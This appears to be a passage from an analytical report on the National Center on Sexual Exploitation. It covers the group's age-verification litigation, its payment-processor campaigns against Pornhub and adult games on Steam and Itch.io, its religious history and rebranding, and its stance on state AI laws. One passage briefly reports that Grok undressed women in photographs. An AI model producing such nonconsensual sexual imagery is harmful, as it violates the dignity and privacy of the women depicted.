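Critics also call age-verification laws censorship, but NCOSE's side has won the main constitutional argument over them. The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group, challenged a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages. In a Supreme Court brief for members of the Texas Senate, NCOSE's lawyers argued that so many children see pornography online that filters alone have plainly failed. In June 2025 the Court upheld the law by six votes to three, holding that it burdened adults' speech only incidentally. By then NCOSE's law center was helping to sue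 several sites under a similar law in Kansas. The ruling leaves open whether such checks work and how much they reduce privacy. Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2025), in *The Anti-Porn Crusade Comes for Online Games*, reports that under Britain's version people have had to show identification to read anti-smoking material. The Texas law also applies only to sites with a large share of sexual content, so the decision doesn't clearly settle whether Congress could require age checks for general-purpose chatbots.

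### How pressure travels through payment companies

A campaign aimed at payments doesn't need a law. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard set rules for the banks and payment processors that handle card payments for merchants. A processor that breaks the rules risks losing its place on the network, so it requires platforms to follow them. Platforms can't easily survive without card payments, so they impose the rules on the people who make the videos or games. Payment Expert's *Why payments firms are being pulled into AI accountability debates* (2026) calls the networks "natural chokepoints" because a few companies carry most online commerce.

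NCOSE has worked this way for years. In May 2020 McNamara, who then ran the group's international arm, signed a letter asking card companies to cut ties with pornography sites. NCOSE's *Advocates in 13 Countries Call on Credit Card Companies* cites a precedent from 2015, when Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for Backpage. In December 2020, after The New York Times reported on child sexual abuse material on Pornhub, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving the site. Within days Pornhub removed millions of videos and tightened its checks on uploads. NCOSE says Visa had opened an investigation at its urging but acted only after the newspaper's report.

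The Pornhub case is awkward for anyone who opposes payment pressure on principle. The abuse was real, and the threat to Pornhub's income led it to purge videos within days, after years of complaints had failed. The purge almost certainly removed many lawful videos too, but Pornhub could not tell which they were because it had not checked its uploads.

NCOSE's further demands are harder to defend. When Visa resumed payments for studio-made pornography from Pornhub's parent company, the group objected that studios can coerce performers too, with GirlsDoPorn as an example. This is a fair argument for stricter checks, and NCOSE does say that "at the very least" Visa should make sites verify the age and consent of everyone shown. Mastercard adopted such a rule in 2021. But NCOSE mainly asks Visa to stop payments to *all* pornography and prostitution platforms, including the subscription site OnlyFans,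 and it also objects to Visa's serving Nevada's legal brothels. This is the clearest support for the charge against NCOSE itself, because such a ban would cut off payments to adults who consented to everything and broke no law.

### Steam and Itch.io

The dispute extended to fiction in 2025. In April, Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualization of women and girls, objected to *No Mercy*, a game that invited players to commit incest and rape. The game's creators withdrew it from Steam, Valve's large online game store, and the smaller store Itch.io banned it. Collective Shout then said it had found hundreds more such games. In July it published an open letter asking Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and three other companies to stop processing payments on platforms that hosted games with themes of rape, incest or child sexual abuse.

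McNamara signed the letter, along with other activists and academics, but NCOSE did not lead this campaign. According to 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago*, Collective Shout found the games through tags, which players add on Steam, often as a joke. The group would not name the other games and did not answer when 404 Media asked whether anyone had played them. The reporter also asked NCOSE whether it had looked at the games or the research before signing. A spokesperson replied that Collective Shout had "collected and analyzed the materials" and could "best speak to everything they found".

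That reply avoids the question and strongly suggests that NCOSE did not check. Campaign groups often sign an ally's letter on trust, but doing so is a serious lapse when the letter could be read as asking payment companies to cut off two whole stores.

404 Media also cites a PC Gamer journalist who doubted the figure of nearly 500 games. He counted 456 entries for games withdrawn from Steam since mid-July, many of them duplicates, add-ons or unrelated titles. But he counted withdrawn games rather than tagged ones, so his count doesn't really test Collective Shout's claim. The better objection is that no one can tell from a tag whether a game celebrates rape or is about surviving it.

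Within days of the letter, Steam banned "certain kinds of adult content" that might break its payment companies' rules. It removed relatively few games, most of them explicit and incest-themed. Itch.io was less able to judge games one by one. Dodds reports in *‘Financial companies shouldn’t be in this position’* that it hid everything with an adult label from its search results, more than 20,000 titles in all. Among them was *Mouthwashing*, a praised horror game about the aftermath of sexual abuse. Brown also names *Consume Me*, an award-winning game about a teenager's dieting and body image. By early August, Itch.io had restored free adult games to its search results but was still negotiating over paid ones.

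Collective Shout said it had never meant to target adult content generally or LGBT creators, and it blamed Itch.io for poor moderation. That criticism has some merit, because a store that had sorted its games properly could have removed fewer. But Itch.io's founder said the store had to act urgently to protect its ability to take payments. Campaigners who ask for an immediate cutoff have reason to expect a crude response from a small company.

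Mastercard denied any part in it. The company said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that "we allow all lawful purchases on our network", in a statement printed in full in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). Valve replied that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly and had instead dealt with the processors and their banks. According to Valve, the processors then rejected its policy of distributing legal games, citing Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to the Mastercard brand.

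Both accounts can be true, since Mastercard's rules could have led to a demand on Steam even if Mastercard made none itself. Mastercard says it allows all lawful purchases, but its rule, quoted in Techdirt's *Mastercard Claims NSFW Game Bans Aren’t From Them*, bars not only illegal transactions but also any that "in the sole discretion of the Corporation, may damage the goodwill of the Corporation". One example in the rule is the sale of patently offensive images without serious artistic value. Visa's role is less clear. Itch.io's founder said that a Visa "policy notice" had made PayPal and Stripe question their business with the store, and Visa did not comment.

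### Whether private pressure is censorship

Brown, who opposes these campaigns, concedes that a private group pressuring private companies "is not actually censorship", a term she reserves for governments. She calls it "adjacent" to censorship, partly because politicians tend to join in, as Britain's technology secretary had by condemning *No Mercy*. Brown also thinks payment companies should be free to turn away customers they dislike, though she wishes they wouldn't.

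Critics usually reply that this freedom means little when so few companies control the payments. A store that loses Visa and Mastercard has almost no alternative, unlike a writer who can take a rejected book to another publisher. Rainey Reitman, founder of the Financial Censorship Project, told Dodds that closing an account is often cheaper for a payment company than paying staff to resolve a complaint about it. Even Valve could not get Mastercard to talk to it, so an independent game maker has no realistic way to appeal.

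Payment companies already refuse some lawful businesses, such as cannabis sellers and gambling sites, and Payment Expert asks why they should not also refuse practices that facilitate exploitation. They have no good reason to process payments for nonconsensual material. The comparison fails for drawn or written fiction, because refusing it protects no victim. Even someone who doesn't call the result censorship can think that a company with this much control over lawful speech should publish clear rules and hear appeals.

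In 2026 the US government began to press payment companies not to deny people service. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, whose agency also enforces the TAKE IT DOWN Act, warned the heads of Mastercard, Visa, PayPal and Stripe against doing so over political or religious views. PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games?* notes that the letters grew out of conservative complaints and contain no promises about adult games. Still, Ferguson told Mastercard not to tolerate unlawful refusals by companies on its network, and Steam's trouble arose with companies at that level. A federal banking regulator has also listed adult entertainment among nine industries whose access to services large banks had restricted. A proposed rule would stop regulators from treating a customer's reputation as a risk, but banks could still make their own business decisions.

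McGrady (2026), in *Court*, reports that a federal judge ruled in July that Visa must face new claims of profiting from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub and its sister sites. A payment network that fears such suits may find it simpler to avoid adult sites than to inspect them, whatever the FTC advises.

The payment dispute now extends to AI, though NCOSE has not led that effort. State attorneys general asked Visa and others in 2025 how they cut off sellers of deepfake tools, and the investor group Bowyer Research put a proposal for a report on AI-made abuse imagery to Visa's 2026 shareholder meeting. NCOSE's page on Visa has noted since March 2024 that people were using the network to sell sexual deepfakes, but the group does not appear to have asked card companies to cut off AI companions. *New Research Finds Apple App Store and Google Play Target Users* (2026), part of NCOSE's April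 campaign against nudify apps, asked the two app stores to remove the apps' advertisements and the ability to search for them. NCOSE may not need a separate payment campaign, since its standing request that Visa drop all pornography platforms would already cover sites that sell AI-made pornography, even if it depicts no real person.

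## Its religious-conservative roots and its bipartisan allies

Critics who think NCOSE cares more about opposing pornography than preventing abuse often cite its past. For about fifty years it campaigned against obscenity, often in religious terms, and it also attacked gay rights. NCOSE replies that it has changed and now works with groups across the political spectrum.

### The obscenity campaigns

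The group began as Operation Yorkville, a neighborhood campaign on the Upper East Side of Manhattan. Its early newsletters named a Lutheran minister, a rabbi and a Jesuit priest as its founders. Another Jesuit, Morton Hill, soon became its public face, and the group later credited him as the founder. Accounts of what prompted the campaign also vary, as Bates shows in *Father Hill and Fanny Hill* (2010). In one, a mother discovered that sixth-grade boys were passing around sadomasochistic magazines. In another, two children found "salacious publications" in an envelope on a trash can beside their school.

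Bates describes the group as nonsectarian but far from secular. It warned that indecent magazines led children to perversion, atheism and violence, and it listed "an expanding teenage homosexual population" among the effects of pornography. In 1963 it arranged for a 16-year-old girl to buy *Fanny Hill*, an erotic novel from the 1740s, at a Manhattan bookstore, and Hill helped her mother file charges. Prosecutors also tried to stop sales of the book to adults, partly at the group's urging. Both cases failed in New York's highest court, and in 1966 the US Supreme Court ruled that the novel was not obscene.

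The group insisted at the time that it opposed censorship, and it spoke mostly about minors. Bates thinks it sometimes used children as a pretext for a ban for everyone. By 2010 the group, long since renamed Morality in Media, openly wanted to keep pornography from adults too.

Morality in Media also belonged to the Coalition for Marriage, an alliance of religious-right groups that opposed legal recognition of gay couples. In April 2009, the Iowa Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage on the same day that a gunman murdered 13 people in Binghamton, New York. Morality in Media's president, Robert Peters, responded with a statement headed "Connecting the Dots: The Line Between Gay Marriage and Mass Murders". According to Mother Jones' *Gay Marriage Leads To Mass Murder?* (2009), Peters denied that he was blaming the gay rights movement. He argued that the sexual revolution, which he saw as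 the force behind "gay marriage", went along with a decline in morality and faith, and that this decline caused the killings. His argument is less crude than the headline, but the headline was the group's own, and the timing of the two events is not evidence for the headline or the argument.

Morality in Media received $300,000 in federal money between 2005 and 2007 to have retired police officers review the public's complaints about online obscenity, but no obscenity prosecution had resulted by 2007. Bates concluded in 2010 that the group had little influence left and "increasingly, talks only to itself".

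### The change of name

Five years later it became the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Its president, Patrick Trueman, wrote in a letter to supporters, *We Changed Our Name!*, that journalists and potential supporters dismissed the group as soon as they saw the word "morality". He said the new name would reach more people and better convey the links between pornography, trafficking and child abuse. Trueman promised to go on fighting for "morality and decency" and assured supporters that "We are still working towards the same goal." He also reported that the website's monthly visitors had risen from 30,000 at most to more than a million.

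The letter is strong evidence that the change was partly marketing, but it doesn't show that the concern with exploitation was fake. Under its old name, the group had already formed a coalition that included feminists, anti-trafficking organizations and religious leaders. In 2007, the group had signed a letter to President George W. Bush that linked trafficking to the spread of obscenity.

The sociologist Ronald Weitzer quotes that letter and, in *The Campaign Against Sex Work in the United States* (2019), describes the new name as part of a modernization "from morality to exploitation". He argues that appeals to traditional values no longer persuade enough of the public or enough legislators, so campaigners have turned to arguments about secular harms such as trafficking and damage to public health.

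According to Weitzer, the religious right and the feminists who wanted to abolish the sex trade both fought pornography in the 1980s but had almost no contact. In the 2000s they began to hold joint events and use some of the same language, while setting aside their disagreements on other issues. Weitzer thinks the feminist groups accepted right-wing partners partly because this let them present the cause as bipartisan.

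He has his own position in this dispute, which is that exploitation varies a great deal between kinds of sex work. He classes NCOSE's side as a "moral crusade", a category he defines partly by exaggeration, so whether NCOSE exaggerates has to be shown claim by claim rather than inferred from the label.

### What 719 press releases can show

The most systematic study of the group's language is *Internet Governance and Moral Entrepreneurs* (2023), by internet researchers Zachary McDowell and Katrin Tiidenberg. They looked for recurring patterns in 719 of the group's press releases from 1996 to 2022 and compared them with older releases and news reports. They also read the material on three laws separately: 108 items on the Communications Decency Act of 1996, 11 on the Child Online Protection Act of 1998 and 76 on FOSTA. They then chose 29 texts for close reading, to see whom the group blamed,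 whom it presented as victims and what it wanted done.

In the releases on the Child Online Protection Act, the group treated all pornography as hard-core and therefore as illegal obscenity. It also argued that pornography led to child abuse, for instance by helping abusers groom children and by creating demand for prostitution. Courts blocked the law and favored filtering software that parents could install. The group had argued against relying on filters and wanted prosecutions instead.

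Between 2017 and 2022, NCOSE came to present sex trafficking as the main problem, Section 230 as the main obstacle and "Big Tech" as the enemy. McDowell and Tiidenberg conclude that NCOSE has systematically tried to drive sexual expression off online platforms, and that it adopted the language of trafficking and exploitation after repeatedly failing to shape legislation. In the journal version of their study, *The (not so) secret governors of the internet*, they add that the group took advantage of the #MeToo movement.

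Press releases are good evidence of what a group chose to emphasize and when, but much weaker evidence of why. The same shift would appear if NCOSE had adopted a more effective vocabulary or if its staff had come to see trafficking as the more serious problem. Some of it may also reflect what Congress was debating. The 1998 law was about children's access to pornography and FOSTA was about prostitution and trafficking, so releases on the two would differ in any case. The wider reading of all 719 releases partly guards against this. Trueman's letter is better evidence of motive than any of the releases, because in it he told supporters why the board had acted.

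### NCOSE's reply and the 2023 statement

NCOSE rejects the labels "conservative" and "religious". It calls itself a nonpartisan and nonsectarian human rights organization whose members span the whole ideological spectrum. On the same page, it describes any defense of pornography or prostitution as "anti-woman and anti-human rights". That position excludes many liberals and libertarians, so NCOSE's ideological range covers only people who agree with it about the sex trade.

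The group has been more forthcoming about its record on gay rights. In December 2023 Dawn Hawkins, then its chief executive, published a statement on its commitment to LGBTQ people. In it, Hawkins expressed "deep regret" for anti-LGBTQ remarks and actions from before a 2011 leadership change and disavowed an old press statement that linked homosexuality to crime. The statement reads as an apology, though Hawkins did not use that word.

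Parts of Hawkins's account are hard to accept. Hawkins wrote that the press statement contradicted what Morality in Media stood for "even then", although the group had linked pornography with homosexuality in the 1960s and its president issued the Binghamton statement in 2009. Hawkins also dated a change of mission to 2011, but the group's 2015 announcement *Our New Logo* described the mission as "the same as it has always been". Hawkins reported finding no record that the group had joined a boycott of Disney over benefits for employees' same-sex partners, though published accounts of the boycott include the group.

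Elizabeth Nolan Brown thinks that an older ethic of sexual purity still underlies this kind of activism, repackaged as protection from trauma. An apology to gay people would not answer that criticism. Hawkins addressed part of it by arguing that opposing the sex trade defends LGBTQ people, who are overrepresented among its victims. In one study Hawkins cites, more than a third of the 215 homeless young adults surveyed reported having been trafficked for sex, and over half of those were LGBTQ. The figures are a good reason to help homeless young people, but they can't show that pornography made by consenting adults harms anyone.

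### Who stands beside NCOSE

The best evidence for NCOSE's claim to broad support is the Senate Commerce Committee's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act List of Supporting Organizations*. NCOSE is second of 124 names, between the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and RAINN. The list also includes the liberal Center for American Progress and the National Organization for Women, along with the conservative Heritage Action and Concerned Women for America's lobbying arm.

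Some of these supporters belong to the alliance Weitzer described. He counts Concerned Women for America among its religious members and Equality Now, another supporter, among its feminist ones. NOW fits that alliance less easily. Weitzer notes that it passed a 1973 resolution in favor of repealing all laws against prostitution, which is nearly the opposite of NCOSE's position. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital-rights group, also backed the Act, though other digital-rights groups opposed it.

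Appearing on the same list of supporters shows only that the organizations wanted the same bill. Meta, Google, Amazon and X Corp. all supported this one, and NCOSE would soon accuse X of normalizing the exploitation of women. Their support for the bill does not show that X or NOW shares NCOSE's views on pornography.

Sponsors of the related bills also come from both parties. Enough Is Enough's *AI Deepfakes, Nudify Apps, and Legislative Efforts* (2026) names Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, as the Senate sponsors of the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims recover up to $250,000. The bill's House sponsors are Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a progressive Democrat, and Laurel Lee, a Republican. Durbin also worked with Josh Hawley, a Republican, on the AI LEAD Act.

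Concern about chatbots and children is just as widespread. In May 2025, representatives of more than 50 organizations, including the conservative Heritage Foundation, signed a National Declaration on AI and Kids' Safety. They asked for independent audits and for extensive testing with minors before a product's release, according to The Daily Signal's *Coalition Calls for Lawmakers, Tech Industry to Make AI Safer for Kids*.

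The Grok scandal brought a similar response from the left. In January 2026 the women's group UltraViolet and 27 allied organizations asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores. UltraViolet's *Open Letter Signed by Coalition of 28 Organizations* (2026) quotes consumer, privacy and women's legal groups and does not mention NCOSE.

### The fight over state AI laws

NCOSE broke most clearly with the Trump administration over federal preemption, a national rule that would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. In June 2025, a budget bill in Congress included a ten-year ban on such state laws. NCOSE's *Senate Must Reject AI Moratorium in Budget Bill* (2025) called the ban "a Trojan horse", and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. When the administration then planned to act against state laws by executive order, NCOSE (2025) objected in November and again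 in December.

It also signed the Institute for Family Studies' letter, *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy*, asking the president not to sign the order. The other signers included Common Sense Media, the American Psychological Association's advocacy arm and Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The Digital Childhood Alliance, where Hawkins later took a role, also signed, so the signers of such letters are not all fully independent. President Trump signed the order in December.

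NCOSE has continued its opposition, asking supporters in *The Threat to Erase State AI Online Safety Laws Is Imminent* to oppose eleven bills in Congress that would override state laws on AI or children's online safety. It also argued that Congress had not passed a single child online safety bill in 25 years, which is an exaggeration if one counts the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In March 2026, as the White House published a national AI framework, NCOSE joined the policy council of a new coalition, Alliance for Better Future. The Daily Signal's *Pro-Family Tech Coalition Launches to Protect Kids From AI Threats* (2026) reports that many child-safety advocates thought the framework too weak.

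NCOSE supports some federal rules. In April 2026, it endorsed a Senate bill that would require parental consent before a child could open a chatbot account. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support* (2026), McNamara praised the bill for letting state attorneys general enforce it alongside the FTC.

NCOSE fought a Republican president on this for months, which a group that simply served the Republican Party would hardly have done. But it remained allied with the religious right. Center for Arizona Policy and Kansas Family Voice, both socially conservative, signed the letter to the president, and The Daily Signal calls the coalition that NCOSE joined in March "family-first". NCOSE is probably right that it is nonpartisan, in the sense that it will work with or against either party, but its claim to have no place on the political or religious spectrum is much less convincing.

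### How much the history should count

These alliances may lend respectability to a campaign against all pornography. NCOSE surely benefits, because a senator who sees its name next to RAINN's has little reason to ask about its request that Visa stop serving every pornography site. The alliances may also show that people of all political views now recognize sexual deepfakes as a serious harm. The evidence for this is better, since groups that disagree with NCOSE about prostitution backed the same law, and UltraViolet asked in its letter for tougher action against Grok than NCOSE had. RAINN's support for a law on nonconsensual images is good evidence that the images are harmful, but not that OpenAI should refuse to write erotica for adults.

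NCOSE's religious origins don't disprove a claim that others can check. For example, researchers with no link to NCOSE documented that Grok undressed women in photographs.

NCOSE's origins matter more where outsiders have to rely on its word or guess at its intentions. It did not publish the prompts it used to test Grok's characters, so readers have to decide how far to trust the people who ran the tests. They also have to decide how far to trust its choice of studies on pornography. Its history is also a reason to examine how its child-safety proposals would affect adults, because Operation Yorkville spoke mostly of minors while encouraging prosecutors to seek a ban on *Fanny Hill* for all readers. That example is sixty years old and weak evidence on its own, but it counts for more because NCOSE's demands on xAI followed a similar course, from keeping children away from sexual chatbots to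 removing sexually graphic content for all users.
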